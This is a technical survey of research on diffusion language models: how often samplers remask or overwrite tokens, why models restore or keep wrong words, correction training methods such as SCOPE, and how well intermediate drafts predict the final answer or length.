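| Remask if another word has a probability above 0.9 | 1.7 | 87 |
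| Remask if the current word has a probability below 0.3 | 69.2 | 93 |
| Most permissive remasking settings | over 1,000 | below 88 |

The same model on the same problems made from 1.7 to more than 1,000 revisions per answer. A revision rate therefore describes a model together with its sampler and settings. *CoDR* also supports this, since its counts rose when it grouped words at random.

In the rows with 1.7 and 69.2 events, the sampler could remask each position at most once, so the number of events equals the number of positions ever revised. That is about 0.5% and 21% of an average answer, respectively. The most permissive settings remasked each position about three times or more on average.

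The accuracy figures are less reliable than the counts. Yao chose the setting with 69.2 remasks after comparing many settings on these same 100 problems, which tends to favour a setting that got lucky on them. On all 1,098 CMATH problems, its lead over editing was about half as large, and Yao's later paper found almost no lead.

Yao also compared the final answers under the two rules on the full set. Remasking was right and editing wrong on 104 problems, and the reverse was true on 39. The choice of rule therefore changed whether the answer was correct on about 13% of the problems. But this comparison uses two separate runs of each problem and does not show whether a draft in either run ever contained the other answer. It is therefore not a count of net revisions.

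Schiff and colleagues report how often ProSeCo runs its correction procedure, but their main results do not include how many words it changes. When their small model generated texts of 1,024 tokens, it made three correction passes after every step that revealed words. In a run of 1,024 passes, 256 revealed words and 768 were correction passes. A word revealed halfway through the run went through about 384 correction passes, each of which could have changed it, though presumably most did not.

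### Which rates can be compared?

The next table puts the main counts side by side. The last column divides each count by the number of positions in its denominator.

| Model and event | Text | Mean count | Denominator | Events per 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, acceptance withdrawn | six task types | 7.5 | canvas of 256 positions, with padding | 2.9 |
| RemeDi, token remasked | MATH-500, level 1 | 9.1 | block of 32 tokens | 29 |
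| RemeDi, token remasked | MATH-500, level 5 | 14.0 | block of 32 tokens | 44 |
| LLaDA2.1-mini, token overwritten | CMATH | 12.4 | answer of about 334 tokens | 3.7 |
| LLaDA2.1-mini, token remasked below 0.3 | CMATH | 69.2 | answer of about 334 tokens | 21 |

DiffusionGemma's 7.5 is the count for a whole generation, while RemeDi's 9.1 is the count for a block of 32 tokens. At RemeDi's level 1 rate, a 334-token answer would have about 95 remasks.

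The rates per position, 2.9 and 29, aren't comparable either, so they don't show that RemeDi is ten times as likely to revise a word. DiffusionGemma's denominator includes padding. Its sampler also made only 3 to 17 acceptance calls per generation on average, while RemeDi takes 32 steps to fill 32 positions, so a word in RemeDi has many more chances to disappear. The texts differ too, and RemeDi's results show that the type of text affects the rate.

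Comparing the two LLaDA2.1 rows is also misleading because a direct edit always changes the word, while a remasked position may get the same word back. The 69.2 remasks could therefore change fewer words than the 12.4 edits.

Comparisons are more reliable when the model and the rule stay the same. RemeDi's figures can show that it remasks more often on code than on general requests, and the CMATH figures can show that changing the threshold multiplies the number of events, but neither shows how much of a draft survives.

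### The missing measurement

None of these papers reports net revision by step and by kind of content. Someone who reads a draft halfway through a run needs those figures to estimate what share of the visible words will differ in the finished text, and whether those words are likely to be punctuation or part of the answer.

Measuring how often revealed tokens are revised would require the whole canvas after every step and a record of which tokens the sampler had revealed. A program would have to align each canvas with the finished text, so that one inserted word doesn't make every later word count as changed. For each stage of the run, it could then compute the share of revealed tokens that differ from the finished text, with separate figures for final answers, numbers, names, negations, other words, punctuation and padding.

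The breakdown by content matters because a low overall rate can hide important changes. Suppose two models each change 3 of the 100 tokens visible at the halfway point. One changes three commas, while the other changes the answer, its unit and the word "not". Both have a net revision rate of 3%, but only the first model's draft was a good guide to the finished text.

The measurement would take little compute for DiffusionGemma. The whole study by Asaria and colleagues took about 0.9 hours on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The function they recorded also receives the canvas and the model's predictions at every call, so a similar recorder could save the words as well as the accepted positions.

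## Why do models often keep words they are free to change?

In several experiments, models kept most of their words when the sampler allowed changes, or wrote the same words again after the sampler had removed them. This is the main reason to trust a draft even when the sampler can revise any word. How strong a reason it is depends on why the model keeps its words. It may have settled on the right word, or it may be unable to recognise a wrong one.

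### WINO withdraws words and the model writes them again

In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) examined WINO ("wide-in, narrow-out"), a sampler that adds remasking to an existing masked model without further training. At each step, WINO reveals the most confident prediction in the current block and any others with a probability above a threshold. It also masks any visible word whose probability, given the rest of the draft, is below a second threshold (0.8 in the main experiments).

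To get that second probability, the model has to predict a visible word without direct access to that word. WINO does this by appending a copy of the block filled with masks. Each "shadow" mask has the same text position as its counterpart in the real block but cannot attend to the word there. A single pass therefore fills gaps and checks every visible word in the block. The word being checked still influences the prediction indirectly, because neighbouring words can attend to it and carry traces of it into deeper layers. To avoid endless loops, WINO always withdraws fewer words than it revealed in the previous step.

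WINO's developers reported gains in speed and accuracy. They compared it mainly with samplers that reveal a fixed number of tokens per step, and mostly used blocks of 128 positions or more. Frković and colleagues instead compared it with Fast-dLLM, which uses the same kind of reveal threshold but never withdraws a word. They tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on 256-token answers, with reveal thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They also tested COVER, which estimates a hidden word's probability differently. The table shows how each method's best accuracy differs from Fast-dLLM's, in percentage points, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP.

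| | LLaDA, blocks of 32 | LLaDA, blocks of 128 | Dream, blocks of 32 | Dream, blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WINO | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| COVER | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −5.7 |

With blocks of 32, the usual setting for these models, WINO's gains were small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and a run took up to 1.3 times as long. WINO gained more with blocks of 128, but it still scored lower than Fast-dLLM did with blocks of 32. In long blocks, models become too confident in the end-of-text token, which disrupts the order in which they write. Remasking seems to repair some of that damage, which shorter blocks avoid.

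Accuracy hardly changed because remasking rarely changed the tokens. When WINO remasked a token, the model restored the same one about 75% to 90% of the time on LLaDA and about 85% to 95% of the time on Dream. In a separate experiment with random sampling on LLaDA, WINO remasked about 4% of positions. If the model restored tokens at a similar rate there, only about 1% of positions ended up with a different token.

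WINO's threshold accounts for some of these returns. The sampler masks a word with a probability of 0.7 because it falls below the threshold of 0.8, even though the word is still clearly the model's top choice, since no other word can have a probability above 0.3. But when Frković and colleagues masked only words that were no longer the model's top choice, accuracy stayed about the same, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the small gains.

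### Why do the same words come back?

The surrounding text could lead the model to restore a remasked word, since the model wrote much of that text while the word was in place. Frković and colleagues tested this by also masking one or two neighbours on each side, or words revealed in the same step or the next one. The original words came back at least as often, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because most of the draft remained visible.

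Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, seems to explain only a small part of the return rate. Sampling from the model's probabilities at remasked positions instead lowered the rate only slightly and had no significant effect on accuracy.

Frković and colleagues conclude that WINO finds the right positions but the model has no better words to put there. The first claim has weaker support. WINO's shadow predictions agreed more than 96% of the time with a full test, in which the model predicts each word with only that word masked. This shows that WINO accurately measures the model's confidence in each word, but not that the low-confidence words are wrong.

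The return rate also can't be used to tell whether an answer is right. On GSM8K, it was 74.6% for correct answers and 77.9% for incorrect ones. On MBPP, it was 81.9% for both.

### Random sampling makes revision more useful but reduces variety

Remasking has more to correct when the sampler draws tokens at random, because some of those tokens are poor choices. At a temperature of 0.8, a common setting for reinforcement learning on these models, WINO raised LLaDA's single-answer accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over Fast-dLLM. The gain was only 0.7 points when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 answers was correct. At a temperature of 1.5, the gains were 1.6 points with a single answer and 0.3 points with 64.

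Entropy gives more direct evidence than the shrinking advantage that the answers became less varied, because the advantage could also have shrunk if both samplers were running out of solvable problems. On MATH-500, the positions that WINO later remasked had an average entropy of 1.15 when the model first filled them and 0.43 when it last filled them. The average for all positions under Fast-dLLM was 0.64. WINO thus tends to remask the positions where different runs might have diverged, and the model then fills them with much less uncertainty.

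The benefit was larger with dUltra, a trained sampler that decides at random which positions to reveal. Adding WINO's remasking raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points and took only about two more passes. dUltra reveals words quickly, so it probably leaves more mistakes to correct. So even without retraining, a model's gain from revision depends on how the sampler reveals words.

### Preservation bias

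WINO hides a word before the model predicts it again. Other samplers leave the word visible, so the model may copy it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, measured this copying in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They took positions where the model had confidently written a wrong word, left that word in place and had the model predict the position again. They repeated the test after brief correction training called SCOPE.

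| Prediction where the visible word is wrong | Before SCOPE | After SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong word | 70.1% | 17.0% |
| The original word | 9.2% | 50.2% |
| A different wrong word | 20.7% | 32.8% |

Yu and colleagues use the term "preservation bias" for this tendency to repeat wrong words. "Wrong" here means different from the original text, so some of the repeated words may have been acceptable alternatives.

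Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to LLaDA's training, in which visible words are always correct. During generation, the model's own mistakes appear in the same form as correct words.

They also suggest that mistakes reinforce themselves. In an autoregressive model, the probability of a word is fixed when the model writes it. A diffusion model reads in both directions, so it can choose later words to fit a mistake, and those words then make the mistake look more plausible.

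Their test gives this idea little support. On 200 GSM8K problems, they asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, expecting early answers to do more damage by misleading the reasoning. But with a sampler that allows revision, the unmodified model scored higher with the answer first (55.0%) than with the reasoning first (46.0%).

### D3IM removes the sampler's protection

The sampler in that test was D3IM, which Yu and colleagues designed so that no word stays just because it is already there. At each step, the model predicts every position in the block. The sampler keeps the most confident predictions, up to a number that rises evenly over the run, and masks everything else.

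When D3IM fills a canvas of eight positions in four steps, it keeps two, four, six and finally eight predictions. Suppose the draft contains "hour" after the second step, and the model's top prediction for that position in the third step is "minute". If its confidence is among the six highest, "minute" replaces "hour" directly. If not, the position becomes a mask. "Hour" stays only if the model predicts it again with enough confidence.

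Yu and colleagues derive the method from a general formula in which each step mixes three operations:

next token = a × (model's prediction) + b × (mask) + c × (current token), where a + b + c = 1

The weights must also keep the share of masks on schedule. For that share to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, b + 0.5c must equal 0.25. The ordinary sampler never remasks, so b is 0 and c is 0.5. The standard theory treats the prediction at a visible position as the word already there, so both a and c keep that word. D3IM sets c to 0, which makes b 0.25 and a 0.75, and uses the model's actual prediction at every position. In practice, it chooses which positions to mask by confidence instead of at random.

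The next table gives the accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 64 steps, before and after SCOPE training.

| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary sampler | 55.3 | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| Original model, D3IM | 48.0 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| After SCOPE, ordinary sampler | 52.8 | 19.2 | 6.7 |
| After SCOPE, D3IM | 68.3 | 23.6 | 29.3 |

Without the new training, the model did worse when it was free to revise. On one GSM8K problem, D3IM made 274 changes, many of them switching the same position back and forth between a word such as "the" and a line break. A model can therefore keep its confident mistakes while it repeatedly revises words that don't matter. In Yu and colleagues' examples from the retrained model, the changes were useful, such as "hour" to "minute", and most positions changed only once.

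Direct overwriting hurt the original model's accuracy but improved it after SCOPE training. On 200 GSM8K problems, blocking such overwrites raised accuracy from 47.0% to 63.0% before the training and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 66.0% afterward.

### What SCOPE changes in training

SCOPE stands for "Self-Conditioned On Prediction Errors". Like ProSeCo, it trains the model on its own mistakes, but it imitates the partly masked drafts that D3IM produces:

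1. The program masks part of a real text, on average about half of it.
2. The model fills the gaps with randomly drawn words, at a temperature high enough to produce errors in roughly 20% to 45% of cases.
3. The program keeps the 30% of these words that the model was most confident about and masks the others again.
4. The model reads the resulting draft and learns to predict the original word at both the filled and the masked positions.

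Keeping the most confident words trains the model on the mistakes it would otherwise be least likely to change. The loss leaves out the original words that the program never masked. Including them lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.3% to 57.5%, probably because most of the training then rewarded the model for keeping words that were already right. Training took about 20 minutes on one A100 processor and adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.6% of the model's total. The same amount of ordinary training left accuracy with D3IM at 46.2%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

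The improvement did not carry over to other samplers. On GSM8K, ReMDM's confidence-based version fell from 54.8% to 52.5% after SCOPE, while Tolerator, which completes a draft and then refines it, went from 65.4% to 65.7%. Tolerator's score before SCOPE also complicates the claim that the model is the bottleneck. It was ten points above the ordinary sampler's score on the same model, so a good revision procedure can evidently raise accuracy without retraining.

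Yu and colleagues tested only LLaDA-8B, with one run per result. D3IM with SCOPE did not always beat the original model with the ordinary sampler. On MBPP with 256 steps, it scored 36.6%, compared with 39.2% for the original. They note that replacing single words can fix a unit or a digit but cannot reorganise a solution that takes the wrong approach.

### Can a model find the mistake in a finished text?

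Before a model can correct a word, it has to identify that word as a likely error. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested this by taking complete, correct programs and replacing one operator, name or number with another of the same kind, such as "==" with "!=" in a function that checks for prime numbers. They kept only the altered programs that failed their tests. They then ran the model on each program and checked whether the altered token had the lowest probability of all the tokens in the function body.

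The altered token was the least probable one in 17.8% of cases for LLaDA-8B-Base, 14.7% for a small code model and 9.4% for Dream-7B-Base. It was among the five least probable in 77.0%, 50.9% and 59.0% of cases, respectively. The models' probabilities thus gave some indication of where the error was, but at least one correct token usually had a lower probability than the altered one.

Repair does not always require precise ranking. When the sampler masked every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and let the model fill the gaps, Dream fixed 77.6% of the programs in one round, the best result of the three despite the worst ranking. After four rounds, its success rate fell to 73.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to repeated masking of correct tokens.

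Their training method replaces a tenth of the visible tokens with random wrong ones and adds a loss at those positions. They compared it with ordinary training on the same data, starting from LLaDA-8B-Base.

| Result in % | Mistake ranked most doubtful | Fixed after one round | Fixed after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary training | 15.2 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
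| Corrective training | 60.8 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

The first column covers only HumanEval, while the others average over four sets of programs. After corrective training, the model gave the token actually present an average probability of 0.969 at correct positions and 0.192 at altered ones, so it did learn to assign mistakes a lower probability. Most of the drop after four rounds occurred because the scoring program treated some answers as empty due to how the model formatted them.

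Like SCOPE, this method works better without a loss on correct visible words. In a small model, adding that loss raised the share of programs in which no token looked doubtful from 44% to 53%, and further rounds of revision lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The effect was modest and each version was trained only once, but it suggests that training a model to confirm correct words can also make it too likely to accept wrong ones.

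Random errors make this test easier than real use. When Zhang and colleagues instead drew the wrong tokens from the original model's five most probable choices, corrective training still ranked the mistake first more often than ordinary training, but its lead shrank by about half. Neither kind of training let models repair their own failed programs, which typically differed from the reference solution by 59 tokens. A model that can find one wrong operator may therefore still keep a wrong solution whose parts all agree with each other.

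### Lock-in in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma also sometimes keeps a wrong answer, even though its training includes wrong visible tokens from the start. Engels and colleagues saw cases where the model locked in an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning had settled, and then had difficulty changing them.

Lock-in was common when a correction would have shifted the text that followed. If a draft begins "12 squares, because" and each digit takes one position, changing 12 to 8 means every later word has to move one place to the left. Moving only one of them would garble the sentence, so each word seems to fit best where it is. The model can make such a shift while the text is still uncertain. In the earlier example about square numbers, its predictions at step 3 were split between versions with a two-digit answer, most often 12, and a one-digit answer. By step 4 it had settled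 on one digit and moved the later words.

Engels and colleagues suspect that lock-in also occurred where no shift was necessary. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers and then replaced it. But in some runs, "Gold" only reached second or third place among the predictions, so the 3 stayed.

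They suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain enough about the answer until the reasoning has settled. They did not test this explanation or count how often lock-in happens. Self-conditioning could contribute to lock-in, because it passes the model's earlier predictions to the next step even when the sampler re-noises the word. An experimenter could test both ideas by keeping the answer positions and their self-conditioning vectors cleared until the reasoning is complete, then checking whether wrong answers survive less often.

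### How much does survival say about a word?

A word that survives revision is better evidence of a settled answer when the model is good at rejecting mistakes. Suppose a draft has 1,000 visible words, of which 800 are right, and the model repeats right words 95% of the time. If it also repeats 70% of the wrong ones, as LLaDA did in the test of preservation bias, 760 right and 140 wrong words survive. The share of right words rises only from 80% to 84%. If it instead repeats 17% of the wrong ones, as it did after SCOPE, only 34 wrong words survive and the share rises to 96%.

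A word's survival through many steps is weaker evidence than these figures might suggest, because the steps are not independent. A model that misses a mistake once will probably miss it again for the same reason. A word can persist because the model is poor at detecting errors or because it has settled on an answer. Better correction training could make wrong words in early drafts less likely to reach the final text.

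## How well does an early draft predict the final text?

Survival rates for revealed words cover only part of an early draft, because most of its positions still hold guesses. Someone who reads a draft at step t needs to know how likely its content is to reach the final text:

prediction rate at step t = p(content is in the final text | content is in the draft at step t)

"Content" can mean an exact token at an exact position, an answer or a topic, and the rate may differ for each.

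This rate differs from the share of the final text that is already visible in the draft. Suppose a draft fills 40 of 100 positions, and the final text has the same token at 38 of those 40. The prediction rate is 38/40, or 95%, but only 38% of the final text is visible. The rate also doesn't measure correctness. A draft that claims 7 × 8 = 54 still predicts the final text correctly if the final text makes the same false claim.

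An ordinary masked sampler never changes a token once it is revealed, so revealed tokens always appear in the final text. The model's guesses for positions that are still masked may change, and two papers from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how well those guesses predict the final text.

### Correct answers can appear and then disappear

In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers that LLaDA-8B-Instruct gave during a run. At each step, they extracted an answer from the model's prediction for the whole text, which includes a guess for every masked position. A run of 64 steps therefore gives up to 64 answers. They compared the usual accuracy, which counts only the answer at the last step, with the share of questions for which the correct answer appeared at any step.

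The table gives their results for texts of 128 tokens. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems. The last row gives the share of questions whose correct answer disappeared, out of those for which it ever appeared.

| Result in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the last step | 68.5 | 27.4 | 84.0 | 20.3 |
| Correct at any step | 80.5 | 40.2 | 91.3 | 28.1 |
| Correct answers lost | 15 | 32 | 8 | 28 |

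Wang and colleagues call this pattern "temporal oscillation". Correct answers were less likely to last on the two benchmarks where the model did worst. With a text length of 512 tokens, the difference between the first two rows shrank to 2.1 points on GSM8K but remained at 11.4 on MATH-500.

Later drafts were sometimes less accurate than earlier ones. On SVAMP, the model had the correct answer to about 39% of the questions at the first step. Accuracy then fell noticeably between steps 3 and 20 before recovering.

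### The changes happen at masked positions

Wang and colleagues used LLaDA's usual sampler, which fills blocks from left to right and never changes a revealed token. So when they write that later steps "overwrite" correct answers, those steps aren't revising revealed words. An answer can change only while at least part of the text it depends on is still a guess. Since the answer usually comes at the end of a solution, it remains a guess until the sampler reaches the last block.

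In one example, the answer at step 55 of 64 was 25, which was correct, but the final answer was 2. The sampler may already have revealed the "2" at step 55, with the "5" still a guess. Either way, a log of revealed tokens would contain no revision event. So a reader who fills masked positions with guesses can be misled even when the sampler never remasks anything, and the revision counts in the earlier section would miss every such case.

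### How much can voting across steps recover?

If correct answers often appear at intermediate steps, combining the answers from all steps might recover some of them. Wang and colleagues took a weighted vote across the answers from all steps. The weight grows exponentially with each step, so the last of 64 steps counts almost 150 times as much as the first.

Voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over the four benchmarks and three text lengths. That is about a fifth of the average 7.8 points that an oracle would have gained by picking the correct answer whenever it appeared. When every step had the same weight, accuracy fell in 8 of the 12 settings, because the vote included too many poor early answers.

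On Sudoku, fewer than 5% of the intermediate answers were correct, and voting on texts of 512 tokens reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the model from 5.5% to 2.8%.

### Many correct answers appear early

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, stress how early the correct answer can appear. They ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with 256 positions and kept only the runs that ended with the correct answer. For each run, they found the first step at which the model's top guesses matched that answer.

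| Share of runs in which the correct answer had appeared | After 25% of steps | After 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added as a prompt | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's abstract cites the 97%, but the first row corresponds to LLaDA's usual sampler. The two orders also used different block lengths, which probably accounts for much of the difference. With blocks of 32, the sampler has finished four of the eight blocks at the halfway point, so half the reasoning is missing and nothing near the end of the text is visible. With random order, the half of the tokens visible at that point are spread across the whole text and sometimes include part of the answer.

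The rows also describe different sets of runs. In a separate test with 128 positions, 63.8% of answers were correct with random order and 71.3% with the usual order. If the same holds here, the random-order runs that ended correctly were probably on easier questions, where the answer would likely appear sooner.

Adding "Answer:" shows the model where its answer will go, and this alone tripled the share of correct answers visible at the halfway point. An early answer in a marked place is weak evidence that an answer in free text would appear equally early, and the same applies to the reserved slot in Yeom and colleagues' test.

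### Prophet stops when the answer looks settled

Li and colleagues used this finding to build Prophet, a rule for ending a run early. At each step, Prophet computes the gap between the model's two highest token scores at every position in the answer region. These scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities, so a gap of g means that the first token is e^g times as probable as the second.

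Prophet averages the differences over the answer region and stops if the average reaches a threshold:

| Progress through the run | Threshold | Equivalent probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 7.5 | about 1,800 to 1 |
| Middle third | 5.0 | about 150 to 1 |
| Last third | 2.5 | about 12 to 1 |

It then fills every remaining gap with the current guess. The stopping rule is strictest early in the run, when stopping would save the most steps but the answer is most likely to change.

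On GSM8K, Prophet stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9%, versus 77.1% for full runs. On the HumanEval programming tasks, Prophet used about 83% of the steps, and accuracy was 30.5% with or without early stopping. Evidently, how early a draft is good enough to keep depends on the task.

Prophet could match the accuracy of the full runs while giving different answers, for example by getting ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. When the accuracy differs, the gap is the minimum share of questions whose outcome changed. On TruthfulQA, Prophet raised LLaDA's score from 34.4% to 46.1%, so the outcome changed on at least 11.7% of the questions. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the score fell from 73.8% to 70.5%, a change on at least 3.3%.

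Prophet's results are also strong evidence that later steps can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With 128 positions in a single block, the full run scored 33.1% on GSM8K and Prophet scored 52.2%, so on at least 19% of questions the text was right when Prophet stopped and wrong at the end of the full run. Drafts in that setting predicted the final text poorly because they were often better than it.

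### How can both findings be true?

Wang and colleagues take the runs in which a correct answer appeared and ask how many ended wrong, while Li and colleagues take the runs that ended right and ask how early the answer appeared. A table of 100 invented runs shows how the results fit together. The rows give the answer in the draft at the halfway point, and the columns give what happened to it.

| Answer at halfway | Stayed the same | Changed to the correct answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Total |
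|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | – | 10 | 65 |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 | 5 | 35 |

Of the 70 runs that ended with the correct answer, 55 (79%) already had it at the halfway point. This supports the claim that models often reach the correct answer early. But of the 65 runs that were correct at the halfway point, 10 (15%) ended with a wrong answer.

A reader who doesn't know the correct answer needs a third figure, the share of all halfway answers that stay the same to the end. Here it is 70%, because 55 correct and 15 wrong answers stayed the same. The other two percentages don't determine this share. If those 15 wrong answers had changed to other wrong answers, neither percentage would change, but the share would fall to 55%.

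### Hindsight makes drafts look more informative

Counting a question as solved if any step had the correct answer gives the model many chances to be right. Suppose a model makes ten independent random guesses during a run on a question with four options. Its last guess has a 25% chance of being correct, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten is correct. The difference comes from using the correct answer to choose which step to count.

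Real guesses depend on each other, and a GSM8K answer can be almost any number, so chance explains less there. But someone who sees "25" at step 55 of a live run still can't tell whether it is a correct answer about to disappear or a wrong one about to be corrected. The voting results better show what a reader can learn from the drafts without an answer key, but voting can only be done once the run ends.

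The Prophet study by Li and colleagues also identifies in hindsight the first step at which the guess was right, but the guess could change after that and return later. In one GSM8K problem they plotted in detail, the correct answer became the top guess at step 119 and then stayed. They report that answer tokens generally change less often and settle earlier than the reasoning around them, where most tokens change frequently before the sampler reveals them. So an answer may be readable in a draft while most of its explanation could still change.

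### Do confidence and consistency help a live reader?

A monitor reading drafts during generation can use the model's confidence, as Prophet does, but early confidence can mislead. Wang and colleagues examined GSM8K questions that the model ultimately got wrong. During the early steps, the model was less uncertain on questions where it found the correct answer and then lost it than on questions where it never found it.

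Lu found that the model's confidence became less accurate as a run went on. On the Wikipedia passages from his remasking test, he compared the model's confidence with how often it restored the original word. The average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error, rose from 3 percentage points at the start to 42 at the end. At the end, the model's average confidence was 0.88 for words that matched the original and 0.82 for those that didn't, a difference too small to help much in judging any single word. Some of the words that didn't match were presumably acceptable too, so the calibration error is partly a result of counting only the original word as correct.

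Averages can hide how poorly confidence identifies individual errors. In the tests with altered programs described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that Dream-7B gave correct tokens a probability 0.58 higher on average than wrong ones. This was the largest difference of the three models, but Dream-7B was also the worst at ranking wrong tokens below correct ones.

A live reader can also check how consistent the answers have been so far. Wang and colleagues measure this with *temporal semantic entropy*. They group the answers from different steps by meaning and compute −Σ p log p, where p is the share of steps in each group. The entropy is 0 if all 32 steps give the same answer, and about 0.56 if 24 steps give the answer 25 and the other 8 give 2. It was generally lower for questions that the model eventually answered correctly.

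The same measure can serve as a training target. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for consistent answers, without information about which were correct, accuracy on Countdown rose by an average of 24.7 points. On GSM8K it rose by 2.0 points for short texts and 0.1 for longer ones. The model's answers also became more consistent on every benchmark. Early drafts from a model trained this way should predict the final answer better. But the reward is as high for a consistent wrong answer as for a consistent right one, so consistency may become weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

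### How close are DiffusionGemma's early guesses?

Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma's intermediate guesses with its final text on 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They turned off early stopping, so every canvas went through 48 steps. At each step and position, they took all tokens with a probability above 0.03 and put each token in the first of these categories that applied:

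1. It is the final token at that position.
2. It is the final token at another position, up to ten places away.
3. It is similar to the final token at that position.
4. It is similar to a final token up to ten places away.
5. It is none of these.

"Similar" means that the token is among the 50 closest to the final one in the embedding space of another Gemma model. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories. (One caption in the paper gives the threshold as 0.3, but the method and the related experiments use 0.03.)

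The 85% includes loose matches as well as exact predictions. A guess can match the final token at any of the 21 positions in the window, or any of about 50 tokens similar to each, so more than a thousand different tokens may count as a match. Common words make a match even easier, since most stretches of 21 tokens in English contain a comma or "the". A model that guessed such words everywhere would score well, but its guesses would reveal almost nothing about the answer. Comparing the guesses with the final text of an unrelated response would provide a useful baseline.

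The result also depends on the threshold. When Engels and colleagues instead took the eight most probable tokens at each position, many more fell into the last category, especially late in the run, when the model usually gives one token most of the probability and the other seven are close to noise. The classification therefore supports the interpretability claim that most guesses with noticeable probability relate to the text being written. It doesn't measure how many of those guesses will appear in the same position in the final text.

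The allowance for neighbouring positions makes sense because DiffusionGemma sometimes predicts a word before it has determined where the word will go, which Engels and colleagues call "token smearing". When they asked it for a function that checks whether brackets match, "bracket" was a likely guess at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before it settled into its final places, so a reader could have predicted the word but not its position.

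Some content can't appear early in this way. In a Collatz sequence, where each number is calculated from the one before, the model could not guess more than one number ahead, and the researchers saw no smearing. An early draft may therefore predict a text's vocabulary much better than it predicts the result of a long calculation.

### The length can be clear before the words are

As the photosynthesis example in the first section showed, DiffusionGemma's early predictions of padding indicate how long its answer will be. To turn them into an estimate, Engels and colleagues take the probability of padding at each position i, written p_i, and compute:

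expected length = Σ(1 − p_i)

Suppose a canvas has eight positions. The first four have no chance of being padding, and the others have padding probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The expected length is 4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 5.3 tokens.

Across versions of the photosynthesis prompt that requested different numbers of sentences, the estimated length was already close to the length of the finished answer after the first step and almost perfect after the third.

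This length estimate is the clearest case of an early draft predicting a property of the final text, but the prompt made it easier by specifying the number of sentences. The model could therefore infer much of the length before choosing any words. Prompts that leave the length open would be a harder test. The estimate also can't exceed the 256 positions of one canvas, and it might fail on models such as LLaDA, which assign too much probability to the end-of-text token when they write in long blocks.

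### Is the topic more stable than the wording?

Like length, other coarse properties may settle before the exact words do. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that the model's predicted text quickly becomes close to the final text, while later steps mostly refine the wording. To test this, the experimenters took 100 prompts and added random noise to the model's representation of each one during a short part of the run. They varied when the noise was added and compared each result with an undisturbed run.

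Noise in the early steps changed the meaning of the final text much more than noise in the later steps, which mainly affected the wording. Changes in meaning were measured by the distance between sentence embeddings, and changes in wording by the overlap of short word sequences. Once enough of the text was in place, disturbing the prompt apparently had little effect on the topic.

This evidence about drafts is indirect, because the experiment disturbed the prompt and did not track any draft content into the final text. The order of writing may also contribute to the pattern. With the paper's standard LLaDA settings, the model writes 256 tokens in two blocks of 128, so the first half of the steps produces the first half of the text. Early noise can then change the opening, which the rest of the text depends on. An autoregressive model could show a similar pattern.

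The effect was also small in the paper's method based on this finding, which adds noise early to make repeated answers more varied. With LLaDA, the score for variety in meaning was 35.4 with noise in the earlier part of the run and 34.2 with noise in the later part. The score for variety in wording was also slightly higher with early noise, by less than half a point, so the run does not divide neatly into an early part that affects meaning and a late part that affects wording.

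Lu compared general and exact information inside the model. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict properties of the original word from the model's activations at a masked position.

| Property of the original word | Probe accuracy at the first step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad type, such as name or number | 59.8% | 62.3% |
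| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

The probes recovered the kind of word far more often than the exact word, but that was also the easier task. It had six labels, while the exact-token task had about 3,400, and a third of the tokens in the test had never appeared in the probe's training data. Exact-token accuracy on the rest was 23.4% at the last step. Accuracy in all three rows also rose by only two or three points during the run. These results show that general information is easier to read at every step, but not that the model settles the general idea first and the exact word later.

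Lu's measurements of when guesses stop changing give more direct evidence of the order. Numbers settled first, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns at 4.1 and verbs at 4.5. Function words, such as "of" and "the", and punctuation took about 4.9 steps. All of these are early in a 32-step run, but each passage had only about nine gaps to fill. If the model started with no text, every type would probably take longer to settle, and the order might differ.

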